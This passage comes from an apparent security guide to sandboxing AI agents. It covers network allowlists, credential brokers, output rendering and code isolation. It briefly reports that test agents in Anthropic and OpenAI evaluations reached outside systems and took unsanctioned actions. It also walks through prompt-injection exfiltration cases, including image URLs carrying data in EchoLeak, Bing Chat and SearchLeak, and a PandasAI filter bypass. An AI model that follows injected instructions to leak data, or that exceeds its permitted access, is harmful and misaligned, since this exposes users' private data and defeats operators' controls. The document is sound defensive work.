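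Restricting requests by method would not have worked here, because Cowork calls the model with POST, the same method programs use to upload files. A proxy that blocked POST would have disabled the product.

### What an allowed domain grants

Anthropic had thought of its allowlist as a filter on destinations. After the Cowork disclosure, it concluded that each entry is better understood as a "capability grant", because allowing a domain allows every function a program can reach there. For `api.anthropic.com`, those functions included uploading files to any customer's account.

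A developer may allow `github.com` so that an agent can download code, but the agent could also upload data there. Anthropic and Docker both warn that such broad domains can be used to exfiltrate data. Codex cloud offers a preset list of 71 domains for downloading software components, including GitHub, GitLab, Bitbucket and SourceForge, where anyone can open an account and store files. A user who chooses this list should usually also restrict the agent to fetching, which blocks ordinary uploads but still allows most downloads.

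OpenAI's policy for its own staff blocks `pastebin.com`, a site for sharing text, and automatically allows `*.openai.com`. That pattern covers OpenAI's API, where outsiders also have accounts. OpenAI ties its employees' Codex login to the company's workspace, but this alone would not stop a command from using someone else's API key. Cowork's fix addressed that case by checking the credential on each request.

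Before adding a domain, an administrator therefore needs to know whether a stranger can hold an account there or read what a program submits. This matters more than whether the owner is honest, as Anthropic was in the case of its own API. Allowing a statistics site that offers only downloads grants little access, though the site's operator still receives the address of every page the program requests. Allowing an API that accepts uploads from any customer grants much more, unless the proxy can tie each request to the right account.

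### Working offline after setup

Some tasks need the network only at the start. Codex cloud divides them into two phases. In the first, a setup script installs what the project needs, with full internet access and any secrets the user has configured. Codex then removes the secrets, cuts off internet access by default, and hands control to the agent. If the agent encounters an injected instruction, it has neither those secrets nor an open connection for sending out the project's files.

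This works because the developer's script handles the secrets and the network, and the script doesn't follow instructions in the text it downloads. It doesn't protect against a malicious package installed during setup, which would run while both the secrets and the network are available. A script could also save a secret to a file in the project folder. OpenAI describes removing the configured secrets, so the saved copy would presumably remain for the agent to read.

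This arrangement suits the report assistant well because a setup script could fetch the month's figures from the two sites, and the assistant could then draw charts and write the report offline. But if an agent finds out halfway through a task that it needs another package, a user has to turn on internet access and choose which domains and methods to allow.

OpenAI's hosted containers, which developers use to run code from their own applications, also start without outgoing network access. To allow it, an administrator must set an allowlist for the organisation, and the developer must include a network policy in the request for the container. If the developer omits the policy, the container stays offline.

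Web search can be a separate permission. By default, Codex searches an index of web pages that OpenAI maintains, so commands in the sandbox can stay offline during a search. The results come from stored copies, so the agent doesn't fetch a live page that an attacker has just altered. It also doesn't contact the page's server, which removes one way of passing data to the server's owner. OpenAI still tells users to distrust the results, because a stored page can contain injected instructions. The copy may also be out of date, which would be a problem for a monthly report.

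OpenAI allows its own staff only cached search. For other users, Codex defaults to live search when given full access, so turning off the sandbox also exposes the model to more untrusted text.

### Keeping credentials out of the sandbox

Developers often give a program a key by storing it in an environment variable, a named value the program can read. NVIDIA considers this reasonable when a container runs only the developer's own code, but not when it also runs an agent's commands. NVIDIA's testers also found tokens in code repositories, command histories, and the files where command-line tools store logins.

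A credential broker keeps credentials outside the sandbox and adds them to approved requests. OpenShell does this with placeholders, and it can limit each credential to particular servers, ports and paths. It doesn't use credentials on connections it can't inspect unless the operator makes an explicit exception.

OpenAI recommends a broker to developers who run agents in their own environments. The environment still needs one key to connect to OpenAI, and OpenAI assumes that code written by the agent can read it, so the key can only be used to connect an environment. Cowork similarly keeps the user's credentials in the computer's own password store and gives the virtual machine a token with reduced rights for one session. Anthropic can revoke that token without revoking the user's.

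NVIDIA recommends a short-lived token with a narrow scope, which the operator revokes as soon as the task ends. A stolen one-hour token works only until the hour is up, while a stolen permanent key works until someone notices the theft. Long tasks need a broker that can issue new tokens during the task.

Brokering protects the secret but doesn't limit the access the secret gives. An injected instruction can still make the agent delete entries in a project tracker, because the broker will add the token to that request too. The token should therefore allow only what the task needs, such as reading entries and adding comments.

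A broker alone would not have stopped the Cowork leak either, because the attacker supplied the key. The proxy also has to reject credentials that the operator didn't issue.

### When actual access is wider than the policy

OpenShell's rules on the kind of request are in "audit" mode by default, which means the proxy records a forbidden request but still forwards it. NVIDIA recommends starting this way to find out which requests a task needs, then switching to enforcement. If an operator forgets to switch, the agent can still send deletion requests that the policy forbids. The destination check is separate and blocks unlisted servers from the start.

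Traffic can also bypass the proxy. On Kubernetes, a system for running containers across many machines, OpenShell relies on the cluster's networking software to block direct connections. If that software doesn't enforce the rules, the sandbox loses one of its barriers against such traffic. Some traffic never goes through the proxy, such as requests from the viewer's browser or, as Anthropic notes, from Claude Code's MCP servers and hooks.

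Disclosures by AI laboratories show that an agent's actual network access can differ from what was intended. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported in July that test agents had reached the systems of outside organisations from an environment the company believed was offline. OpenAI reported in August that its test agents had gained internet access and entered third-party systems. OpenAI has separately described unsanctioned actions outside the test range in evaluations by the UK's AI Security Institute.

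Operators can check for such gaps before an agent starts work by trying, from inside the sandbox, connections that the policy should refuse. These should include an unlisted public site, a private address, and a permitted site with a credential from the wrong account. Before the repair, Cowork would have allowed the last of these, even though its domain list was working as designed.

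## Rendering of model output

The reader's browser has its own internet connection, so limits on the sandbox and its network don't restrict it. The kinds of output the application lets the browser display determine what the browser can send or do while it shows a reply.

### From plain text to scripts

| Output | What the reader's software does with it | Blast radius |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | Shows the characters | None by itself, though the text can mislead the reader |
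| Formatted text, such as headings and tables | Lays the text out | The same |
| Links | Contacts a server if the reader clicks | Anything the model put into the address |
| Link previews | Fetches the linked page without a click | The same |
| Images | Fetches the picture without a click | The same, plus the reader's network address |
| Terminal control codes | Moves the cursor, overwrites text and, in some terminals, fills the clipboard | Whatever a command can do that the user approves or pastes without having seen it properly |
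| A web page with scripts, in an isolated frame | Runs the scripts apart from the chat page | Everything the page receives, and every action it may request |
| A web page with scripts, inside the chat page itself | Runs the scripts with the user's login | Everything the user can read or do in the chat application |

The damage that links, previews and images can do depends on which files the model can read, because it can put anything from its input into an address, including the conversation and any file it has read.

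Most chat applications format replies with Markdown, a simple notation that the browser turns into a web page. Markdown includes images and links as well as headings and tables, so a developer who wants only tables may enable the others too.

Link previews are easy to overlook because the chat service creates them, not the AI application. Slack and Discord fetch any address that someone posts in a chat so they can show a title and picture. Willison warns that a chatbot with private data could post an address containing some of it, and the preview would send that data to the server at that address. Applications that post to Slack can opt out of previews.

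Terminal control codes matter mainly for coding agents, many of which run in a terminal. Programs normally use these invisible character sequences for things like colour. If the harness prints a file without filtering it, codes in the file could hide part of a command that is waiting for approval. The harness can prevent this by printing the codes as visible characters. Terminals support different codes, so this row's exact place in the ranking varies.

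### Why displaying an image sends data

A picture on a web page is usually a separate file. The page contains only the picture's address, and the browser fetches the picture from the server at that address. The address can end in extra text, which the server normally records along with the rest of the address.

Suppose the report assistant has read a customer file and then reads an injected instruction on one of the two statistics sites. The model's reply could include an image URL that points to the attacker's server and contains customer data. The harness passes this reply to the analyst's browser as ordinary text. The browser then requests the image, which sends the data to the attacker. The server can return a harmless picture, so the analyst has no reason to be suspicious. Because the request comes from the browser, it never passes through the sandbox's proxy, and taking the sandbox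 offline would not stop it.

One image address can carry a useful amount of data. Base64, a standard way of writing any data in letters, digits and a few symbols, turns every 3 bytes into 4 characters, so 1,500 bytes become 2,000 characters, a length common browsers accept. If a customer's name, email address and phone number take up 60 bytes, that image address would hold the details of 25 customers, and ten such images in one reply would hold 250. An API key would take up only a small part of one image address.

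### Reports and repairs since 2023

According to SecurityWeek, Johann Rehberger and Roman Samoilenko independently found this weakness in ChatGPT in the spring of 2023. Rehberger also found it in Microsoft's Bing Chat, and describes the case in *Bing Chat*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red. A comment or advertisement on a web page could make Bing Chat send out other data from the same page. He reported this on 8 April 2023, and Microsoft told him on 15 June that it had a fix. The visible part of the fix was a content security policy that let the browser load images only from four Bing addresses.

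OpenAI at first declined to fix ChatGPT, but later that year it added a check to the web version. Rehberger examined the check in Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*. Before showing an image, ChatGPT sent the image's address to an OpenAI server to check whether it was safe. The iPhone app he looked at lacked this check because OpenAI had put it in the web page instead of on the server that all versions share. He also couldn't work out how the check determined which addresses were safe. When he tested 36 addresses, one for each letter and digit, 9 passed.

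That still allowed data to leak, but very slowly. Each image could use one of only 9 addresses, so it conveyed at most log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits. Leaking the 1,500 bytes above (12,000 bits) would take about 3,800 images instead of one. Rehberger suggested limiting the number of images in a reply, which would make even this impractical.

Amazon chose a simpler fix for its business assistant, Amazon Q. Willison reported in January 2024 that Amazon had stopped the assistant from outputting any links.

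In October 2025, more than two years after the first reports, NVIDIA said that its red team still found this weakness in AI applications. NVIDIA ranks active content among the three most significant findings from its assessments of dozens of applications, but doesn't say how many had the problem. The weakness probably persists because browsers show images by default, so each new application starts with it.

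### EchoLeak and allowed domains that relay data

Microsoft 365 Copilot can read an employee's email and files. In January 2025 the security company Aim Security found that an outsider could obtain some of this data by sending the employee an email. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes the flaw. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot could retrieve the outsider's email together with internal documents and follow instructions hidden in the email. Its answer then contained an image whose address held internal data, and the employee's software loaded the image automatically, which sent the data to the outsider.

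Microsoft had three defences against this. A classifier looked for injected instructions in incoming text but missed an email phrased as ordinary business. A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers but missed some ways of writing them. The third, the browser's content security policy, blocked images from an attacker's server but allowed a Microsoft Teams address where a service would fetch any other address on request. The browser could therefore send the data to Teams, which passed it on.

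The policy was too permissive because it allowed a service that could contact any server. Cowork's leak had a similar cause. The problem is harder to spot with images, because an administrator who allows a domain for images is unlikely to check whether its server can also fetch pages for anyone who asks.

Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May 2025, a month before the disclosure. Its entry for the flaw, reproduced in the public vulnerability database GCVE, says the flaw affected only a hosted service, so customers had nothing to install. Microsoft knew of no attack on a customer. According to Reddy and Gujral, Copilot now removes some links and embedded images from outside content before the model receives it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability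 Database rated it 7.5.

Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection causing concrete data theft in a production system. This seems too strong, because Rehberger had extracted data from Bing Chat two years earlier, also as a demonstration. The term "zero-click" also needs a qualification, because the employee doesn't have to click anything but does have to ask Copilot a question.

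A similar flaw appeared in Copilot's enterprise search in 2026. The security company Varonis named it SearchLeak, and the Cloud Security Alliance republished its report. The browser began loading an image before Microsoft's filter had finished cleaning the answer. The content security policy allowed requests to Bing's image search, which then fetched an outside address. This attack needed one click on a Microsoft link. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* reports that emails, calendar entries and files were at risk. Microsoft rated the flaw critical and has fixed it.

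Browser limits don't block requests that start elsewhere. An attack using ShadowLeak, a 2025 flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research feature, also began with a malicious email, but the research agent visited the attacker's address from OpenAI's servers. *Compositional Threat Analysis* points out that the user's browser and the monitoring software at the user's company might have no trace of the request. Only a limit on the servers' outbound traffic could have blocked it.

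### Web pages from tools

Charts, maps and forms often need scripts, so an application that displays them has to accept active content and confine it. *SEP-1865* (Salomon, Yosef and colleagues, 2025) sets out rules for this in MCP Apps, an extension of MCP that lets a tool supply a web page for the chat window. *SEP-1865* calls the chat application the host. The current stable version of the extension dates from January 2026, according to Model Context Protocol's *MCP Apps*.

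1. *Declaration.* The MCP server declares the page in advance, and its tools refer to it. The host can inspect the page before any tool runs and record a fingerprint to detect later changes.
2. *Isolation.* When the model calls the tool, the host loads the page in an isolated frame, a web page inside the chat page. Scripts in the frame can't read the conversation from the chat page, use the host's cookies or send the chat page to another address.
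3. *Separate origin.* A host that is itself a web page has to put the tool's page inside a second frame with a different origin, meaning a different combination of protocol, domain and port. Browsers keep origins apart. With a shared origin, scripts in the frame could reach into the chat page.
4. *Content security policy.* The host builds the policy from the domains that the server declared.
5. *Data.* The host sends the tool's input and result to the page as messages.

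For the fourth step, the rule is that a host may restrict a page further but "MUST NOT allow undeclared domains". The server declares domains in four separate lists, which Model Context Protocol's *Interface McpUiResourceCsp* defines:

| List | What it permits | If the list is empty | Damage from a bad entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| `connectDomains` | Scripts exchange data with these servers | No connections | The page can send out everything it has received, in requests of any length |
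| `resourceDomains` | The page loads images, scripts, styles, fonts and media | Nothing from outside | An outsider's script runs in the page, or an image address carries data out |
| `frameDomains` | The page shows other web pages inside itself | No inner pages | A false login form appears inside a trusted chart |
| `baseUriDomains` | The page sets a base address for its shortened links | Only its own origin | Shortened links lead to an outsider's server |

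A developer who adds a domain to the second list to show a logo also lets the page run scripts from that domain. A browser's content security policy has separate rules for images and scripts, but MCP Apps fills both from the same list. The lists also name whole origins, so a developer can't allow one folder of pictures without also allowing a relay elsewhere on the same site.

The policy also permits scripts written directly into the page, since the page arrives as a single document. If the chart page inserted spreadsheet text as HTML, a script hidden in that text could run. The policy would limit where the script could send data but wouldn't stop it from running.

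Under the specification's text, a page with no declared policy can make no connections, but the sample code lets such a page connect to its own origin. This difference should rarely matter, because these pages normally have no server at their own origin. Host developers should still follow the stricter text.

All of these rules apply to the host, and developers write their own host software. The project publishes an example host but doesn't maintain one for real use. A developer can check whether a particular chat client blocks undeclared domains with a test page that tries to load an image from one.

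### Camera, microphone, location and clipboard

A page has to request access to the user's devices separately from the domains it needs. MCP Apps has four such permissions: camera, microphone, location and writing to the clipboard. Each has its own entry, so a dictation page can request the microphone alone. The host may refuse any of them, and Salomon and colleagues tell developers not to assume a request has succeeded. The host can report to the page which permissions and domains it approved.

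According to W3C, which sets web standards, users can also grant or deny such permissions in the browser, and browsers can withdraw them from sites the user no longer visits.

The damage from the first three permissions is obvious. Clipboard access only lets a page write, but it can still cause harm because a user may later paste the text into a terminal and run it. A chart page needs none of the four permissions unless it has a "copy figures" button, which would need the clipboard.

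### A declaration for the chart page

Suppose a small MCP server supplies the report assistant's charts. The Python script has already fetched the figures, and the page contains its own drawing code, so it needs nothing from outside. The server could return this, with the page's code shortened to a placeholder:

```json
{
  "uri": "ui://report-assistant/chart",
  "mimeType": "text/html;profile=mcp-app",
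  "text": "(the page, with its scripts and styles)",
  "_meta": {
    "ui": {
      "csp": {
        "connectDomains": [],
        "resourceDomains": [],
        "frameDomains": [],
        "baseUriDomains": []
      },
      "permissions": {},
      "prefersBorder": true
    }
  }
}
```

- `uri` is the page's name, which tools use to refer to it. It has to begin with `ui://`.
- `mimeType` gives the only type of page that the current version supports.
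- `text` holds the whole page.
- `_meta` and `ui` are containers for the settings that follow, and `csp` holds the four lists of domains.
- `connectDomains` is empty, so the page's scripts can't contact any server. The two statistics sites don't belong here, because Python contacts them and the page doesn't.
- `resourceDomains` is empty, so the page can't load outside images or scripts. It can still show pictures whose data is part of the page, which require no request.
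- `frameDomains` is empty, so the page can't display another site inside itself.
- `baseUriDomains` is empty, so the page can't redirect its shortened links to another site.
- `permissions` requests no devices.
- `prefersBorder` asks the host to draw a border, which helps the analyst see where the chat ends and the page begins.

Omitting the lists would have much the same effect, but a reviewer can see from an empty list that somebody chose it. According to Model Context Protocol's *CSP & CORS*, the server must include the domain settings with the page it returns, not in the earlier registration. If a developer puts them in the wrong place, the strict default presumably applies, and a page that needs outside data won't work.

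Developers will be tempted to load a charting library from a public server instead of including it in the page. One example in the specification allows `cdn.jsdelivr.net`, which distributes packages that anyone can publish. Allowing that server would let the page run code from any of those packages, and the host's advance inspection of the page wouldn't cover code loaded later. Including the library makes the page larger but removes the need to allow the server.

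By default, both the model and the page can call a tool. The tool that draws the chart also needs its `visibility` set to `["model"]`, which requires the host to reject calls from the page.

### What a page can ask the host to do

A page can send requests to the host even when all four lists are empty. Model Context Protocol's *MCP Apps Overview* says a page can call tools and read resources on its server, send messages to the conversation, update the model's context and ask the host to open links. The protocol's newer *Interface McpUiHostCapabilities* adds file downloads. The host decides which of these requests to support, and it can log them or ask the user first.

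Tool calls go to the server that supplied the page, so a page can send data back to that server without declaring a domain. The empty lists protect the analyst only against other servers, which is enough for the analyst's own chart page but not for a page from a stranger.

Links can carry data to any server. The specification doesn't require a link to point to a declared domain, so a page that can't load an image from an attacker's server may still send the host a request to open an address there. The host should show the user the full address and wait for them to agree before opening it.

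*Messages* enter the conversation in the user's role, so the model receives text written by a page as if the analyst had typed it. This is an easy route for prompt injection. The specification makes asking for the user's consent optional. *Context updates* are harder to notice because the host may pass them to the model without displaying them. Their text stays in use until the page replaces it.

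Tools marked for use by a page accept calls only from pages on the same server. But a message from a page can cause the model to use another server's tool, such as email, under the model's own permissions. The host therefore has to treat text from a page as untrusted, even if the frame confines the page's scripts well.

A page can also imitate a login form or a warning from the host, and no content security policy stops a user from typing a password into the page. Salomon and colleagues say that hosts should clearly mark the boundaries of these pages. They also let a page request no border, but a careful host would ignore that request from pages it doesn't trust.

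### Comparing the alternatives

An application that doesn't need interactive pages can use simpler limits. NVIDIA recommends one or more of these measures: allowing images only from a list of permitted sources, showing the full address of each link or requiring the user to copy the link to open it, removing markup, and, as a last resort, disabling all active content.

| Limit | What it stops | What it misses | Cost to users |
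|---|---|---|---|
| Allowlist for images | Automatic requests to unlisted servers | Links, and allowed servers that relay data | Most outside pictures don't appear |
| Full addresses, or links the user has to copy | Links that disguise where they lead | Users who don't read the address | An extra step for every link |
| Removing markup | Every image and link the filter recognises | Unusual notation, and images that load before the filter finishes | Sources lose their links, and harmless formatting may go too |
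| Plain text only | All automatic requests by the browser | Previews made by another service, and misleading text | No charts, pictures or working links |

An image allowlist is the best first choice because the browser enforces it, whatever notation the model uses. Anyone can also inspect it, as Rehberger noted when he compared it with OpenAI's hidden check. The list should be as short as possible, and if it includes no outside servers, none can act as a relay. Fetching outside images through the application's own server would hide the reader's IP address, but it wouldn't prevent a leak if that server requested any URL the model supplied.

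Showing full addresses protects users only if they read them. A long string of letters and digits at the end of an address may be stolen data or an ordinary tracking code, and few users could tell which. Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they were shown, so there is little reason to expect users to judge addresses better. Requiring users to copy links at least prevents accidental clicks.

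Removing markup works well as a second layer of defense, but EchoLeak got past such a filter by using notation it didn't catch, and SearchLeak did so by taking effect before filtering finished. A safer filter builds the displayed reply from a short list of permitted elements, such as headings and tables, and turns everything else into visible text. The filter has to finish before the browser receives anything, so replies can't appear word by word unless it can process each piece safely.

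The analyst needs charts, so the report assistant could not do its main job with plain text alone. The page declared above can show the charts in its isolated frame without contacting any outside domain. In the surrounding chat, the assistant can use headings and tables, block outside images, and print the full addresses of its two sources.

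## Code execution

Once code is running, it can open any file, contact any server and read any credential that its environment allows. A file permission names a folder and a network permission names a server, but a permission to run code usually names a command, which gives little indication of what the code will do. For example, `python chart.py` may draw a chart or delete everything in a folder, depending on what the model wrote in the file.

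The scope of a permission to run code depends almost entirely on where the code runs. If the report assistant runs this command in the analyst's own account, the script has all the analyst's rights. If it runs the command in a container that has no network and holds only the month's figures and an empty output folder, a bad script can do little more than spoil the charts.

### Lists of permitted commands

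Many applications control execution with a list of permitted commands. For a coding agent, any useful list includes a test runner and a package installer. A test runner executes the project's test files, which the agent may have just written, and a package installer can execute code supplied by the package's author. NVIDIA considers such commands equivalent to arbitrary execution once an attacker can influence their inputs. Having a second model review each command offers limited protection, because the reviewer tends to approve commands that developers use routinely.

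A coding agent's list of allowed commands can't realistically leave out those that run tests or install packages. *AgentCgroup* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured Claude Code in 144 runs on software repair tasks. Tests took up 73 per cent of the time spent on shell commands with one model and 45 per cent with another, and package installation took about 10 per cent.

Wang and Zheng (2026) point out in *Sandlock* that hostile code can also rename or reimplement a forbidden program. They use command names only as a signal. For example, when the test runner starts, the harness can withdraw the network access that the installation step needed, and the operating system then enforces the tighter limit on every program.

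A command list is most dangerous when it decides what may run outside a sandbox. According to OpenAI's *Sandbox*, Codex users can write rules that let commands run outside the sandbox if they start with a given prefix. If a user writes such a rule for a test runner, any code in the tests runs with the user's full rights. NVIDIA regards command lists as largely redundant inside a sandbox, though useful as a backup if the sandbox is misconfigured.

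### CVE-2024-12366

PandasAI is a library that answers questions about tables of data by having a model turn each question into Python code, which the library then runs. NVIDIA's *How Code Execution Drives Key Risks in Agentic AI Systems* describes how the company's red team reviewed an internal application built on PandasAI and found that a user's question could cause arbitrary code to run on the application's machine. The public catalogue of software vulnerabilities lists the flaw as CVE-2024-12366.

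PandasAI gave generated code too much access by running it in the application's own environment, where it could use whatever the application could. It relied on a filter to remove dangerous operations before the code ran. The filter allowed certain trusted libraries, but those libraries had loaded others, through which the code could reach dangerous functions. A filter on program text has to anticipate every such route, and Python is too flexible for anyone to list them all.

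The repair took a long time. An outside researcher publicly reported a problem in April 2023. NVIDIA reported more problems in June 2024, and the maintainers blocked the demonstrated attack in July, but in November NVIDIA showed that other routes remained. The maintainers also added a language-model safety check, which NVIDIA says attackers can still bypass, and an extension that runs the code in a container. Only the container limits what the code can reach, but developers have to choose to use it, so an application without it still depends on filtering.

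### What each isolation method shares with the host

Programs open files, start processes and connect to servers by making *system calls* to the kernel, the core of the operating system. Isolation methods differ mainly in how much of the host's kernel untrusted code can reach through these calls. Any sandbox can fail, so a developer needs to know what a failure would expose.

| Method | What the code shares with the host | What a failure would expose |
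|---|---|---|
| Fixed function | The application's own process | Whatever the application can reach |
| WebAssembly | The process that runs it, and the kernel | That process's memory and rights |
| Process sandbox | The kernel, and usually the user's account | The user's files if a rule is wrong; the whole machine if the kernel has a flaw |
| Container | The kernel | The whole machine, including other containers |
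| gVisor | The kernel, through a restricted set of system calls | gVisor's own confined process, then the machine if the kernel also has a flaw |
| Virtual machine | The hardware and the software that divides it up | The host and any other virtual machines on it |

### Fixed functions and WebAssembly

The simplest protection is to run no model-written code. A developer could give the report assistant a function that takes a chart type and two columns of figures and draws the chart. The model then supplies only values, and there is no environment to start. But somebody has to write and maintain a function for every kind of work, which is why many harnesses offer a general shell instead. Functions also have to handle their inputs carefully. NVIDIA warns that a file name or document title can cause a command to run if a program passes it to the shell unchecked.

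WebAssembly is a portable format for compiled programs that began in web browsers. A runtime gives each program its own block of memory. The program can reach files or the network only through functions that the runtime provides, so the developer grants access by choosing which functions to connect.

*WebAssembly and Unikernels* (Fiasco, Besozzi and colleagues, 2025) compared a WebAssembly runtime with small virtual machines. An image-processing program took 149 milliseconds in WebAssembly and 101 in the virtual machine, and a mathematical program took 162 and 151. Compatibility is a bigger obstacle than speed. Python and every compiled library that a script uses must be available in WebAssembly, so a chart script that depends on an unusual package may not run.

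### Process sandboxes

A process sandbox uses the operating system's controls to restrict an ordinary program. On a Mac, Seatbelt applies a profile of rules to the process. On Linux, bubblewrap gives the process its own view of the file system and network. Landlock limits which paths and network ports the process can use, and seccomp limits which system calls it can make.

Wang and Zheng's tool Sandlock combines Landlock and seccomp. The kernel enforces rules that are known in advance, such as which folders a program may write to. A supervising process outside the sandbox decides cases that depend on what the program does, such as which address it is contacting. In ten simple checks, Sandlock blocked or allowed each action as its policy required. Python, make, Node and pytest ran unmodified once they had access to their temporary folders. Sandlock requires Linux 6.12 or later and will not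 start on older versions.

These controls can be awkward to maintain because they depend on the details of each operating system. Codex uses bubblewrap on Linux, and Ubuntu 24.04 restricts a kernel feature that bubblewrap needs. OpenAI tells users to load an additional security profile. If that doesn't work, they can turn off Ubuntu's restriction for the whole machine, which lets bubblewrap run but weakens Ubuntu's own protection.

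### Containers and gVisor

A container has its own view of files, processes and the network, but its system calls go to the host's kernel. *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) compares five sandbox products. In the one based on ordinary containers, the kernel version was the same inside the container as on the host, so a kernel flaw that an ordinary program can trigger would affect both.

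How well a container protects the host also depends on its configuration. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* gives an example configuration that removes administrative privileges, makes the container's own files read-only, cuts off the network and runs the agent as an ordinary user. A container without these settings can be much weaker. Most Linux software runs unchanged in a container. The main upkeep is rebuilding the image, the package of files from which a container starts. Images can be large, and those in Zheng and colleagues' tests averaged 3.5 gigabytes.

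gVisor puts a second kernel, written as an ordinary program, between the container and the host. It handles most system calls itself, so malicious code has to defeat gVisor before it can attack the host's kernel, and even then it can make only a limited set of calls. Pure computation runs at about normal speed, according to Anthropic, but simple system calls take about twice as long, and programs that constantly open and close files can run 10 to 200 times slower.

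*Caging the Agents* (2026) reports a much smaller overhead in a healthcare deployment, where gVisor added 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection and 20 to 40 per cent to sequential file reading. Calls to the model took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds, so users would hardly notice the overhead. It would be noticeable in a coding agent that compiles thousands of small files, and some build tools depend on details of system calls that gVisor doesn't reproduce exactly.

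### Virtual machines

A virtual machine has its own kernel. A hypervisor, the software that divides the physical computer among virtual machines, isolates each one from the host. MicroVMs, such as those created by Amazon's Firecracker, omit most of the simulated hardware to save time and memory and reduce the amount of code open to attack. NVIDIA recommends virtualisation for coding agents because malicious code can attack a shared kernel directly. Wang and Zheng, whose own tool shares the kernel, also recommend a microVM for running hostile code from several customers on one machine.

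Andronchik and Lokhmakov counted how many different system calls each product made to the host during a trivial task. The three microVM products made 5, 13 and 22 different calls, gVisor made 33, and the container product made 57. A lower number suggests that less of the host's kernel is exposed, but it doesn't measure how easily an attacker could break out. Andronchik and Lokhmakov declined to combine their measurements into a ranking.

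They found larger differences in upkeep. The developers of the underlying isolation software usually had a fix ready when a flaw became public, but the products built on it took from 0 to at least 471 days to adopt updates. One hosted service didn't disclose which version it used. An operator who runs an old version of a strong isolation method may be less protected than one who runs a weaker method with current fixes.

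Virtual machines also ask more of users, who have to reinstall their tools and arrange to share files. In *SideKernel*, Prasakis (2026) surveyed 68 users of coding agents and found that fewer than 40 per cent ran the agents in a sandbox. Set-up and file sharing were among the main difficulties. The percentage is only a rough indication because Prasakis recruited respondents informally, largely through a startup community and a university, and some may have used a built-in sandbox without knowing it.

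### Start-up time

Start-up time matters because an agent may run dozens of short commands a minute. Measured start-up times for containers differ widely depending on what has to happen before the code can run. *Decomposing Docker Container Startup Performance* (Khan, 2026) measured containers started from images already on the machine, while *Readie* (Sivaraman, Li and colleagues, 2026) included the time to download the image and load three large Python packages.

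| Environment | Time until ready | Source |
|---|---|---|
| WebAssembly, empty function | 5.6 milliseconds | Fiasco and colleagues |
| WebAssembly, image-processing program compiled at start | 188 milliseconds | Fiasco and colleagues |
| Sandlock process sandbox | About 6 milliseconds | Wang and Zheng |
| bubblewrap process sandbox | About 30 milliseconds | Wang and Zheng |
| Firecracker microVM | 94 to 96 milliseconds, or about 30 if partly prepared | Fiasco and colleagues |
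| gVisor | About 200 milliseconds | Wang and Zheng |
| Docker on a cloud server with a solid-state disk | 0.55 to 0.57 seconds | Khan |
| Docker on a Mac | 1.5 to 1.9 seconds | Khan |
| Container with its image still to download | 17.4 seconds | Sivaraman and colleagues |

These figures were measured on different machines, and Wang and Zheng benchmarked only their own tool and Docker, so their values for bubblewrap and gVisor are approximations. The Firecracker tests used very small special-purpose systems, and a full Linux system would take longer to start. *Kirin* (2026) also found that WebAssembly started faster than Docker, and that its slowest starts were about five times faster than Docker's.

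Stronger isolation doesn't necessarily mean a slower start, since the Firecracker microVMs were ready sooner than the Docker containers even though they have their own kernel. Most of the delay comes from preparing software. In Khan's tests, creating the container's separate views of the system took only about 8 milliseconds, and in Sivaraman and colleagues' test, downloading and unpacking took 15.0 of the 17.4 seconds. An application can also keep one environment open for a whole task so that it starts only once.

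### Anthropic's three arrangements

Anthropic isolates code differently in each of its three main products. In the chat application claude.ai, Claude runs code in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers. The container's files last only for the session, so the user has no lasting workspace. The code can't reach the user's computer or the files on it, but it could endanger Anthropic's own systems and other customers, so most of the security work before launch concerned the company's internal network and services.

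Claude Code runs on the user's computer because a coding agent needs the user's projects and tools. When its process sandbox is enabled, commands can read files and write inside the workspace, but network access is blocked by default. A process outside the sandbox controls whether each command runs inside it. A hurried approval, or an injected instruction that influences this process, can therefore let a command run outside the sandbox.

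Cowork also works on local files but runs its code in a virtual machine. In the original design, the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, so no component could exempt a command from this isolation. Anthropic chose this stricter boundary because most Cowork users, unlike most developers, can't judge shell commands. For example, if Cowork asked them to approve a command that deletes every temporary file in a folder, few could tell which files it would remove.

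This reasoning is sound for Cowork but weaker for Claude Code, because people who can read a command don't always do so, and professional testers approved most of the dangerous commands they were shown. Developers who want Claude Code to run unattended can also use a virtual machine, though it starts more slowly and takes more set-up.

Anthropic adds that established isolation software held up across all three products, while parts the company wrote itself failed, such as the Cowork proxy that let files out. This is one company's experience, but it is a good reason to examine the newest component most closely.

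### What runs outside the sandbox

Claude Code's command sandbox doesn't cover hooks, local MCP tool servers or the built-in file tools, so Anthropic considers it insufficient on its own for unattended work. Anthropic offers a separate sandbox runtime that applies the same kind of operating-system limits to the entire Claude Code process, including these three components. Running all of Claude Code in a container or virtual machine has the same effect.

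If the runtime's settings file is missing, the runtime still starts, with strict defaults, so a successful start doesn't prove that the administrator's settings are in force. Claude Code needs to write to its own configuration folder, so the administrator has to block writes to the files there that define hooks and tool servers. On Linux, the runtime automatically protects certain project files, but it lists them when it starts, so it doesn't protect any that the session creates later.

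### Moving parts of Cowork out of the virtual machine

Cowork originally ran its agent inside a virtual machine, so if the virtual machine failed to start, the agent couldn't start either and the user got no help. Anthropic moved the agent loop, the cycle of querying the model and carrying out its tool calls, to the host. Cowork can now explain the failure and help fix it. Code that Claude writes still runs in the virtual machine.

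Anthropic says that moving the harness out of the virtual machine had minimal effect on security, since the virtual machine still limits the files and network available to code run inside it. But the move puts more software on the user's side of the boundary, so a flaw in how the harness handles a model's reply could now expose the user's account rather than only the virtual machine.

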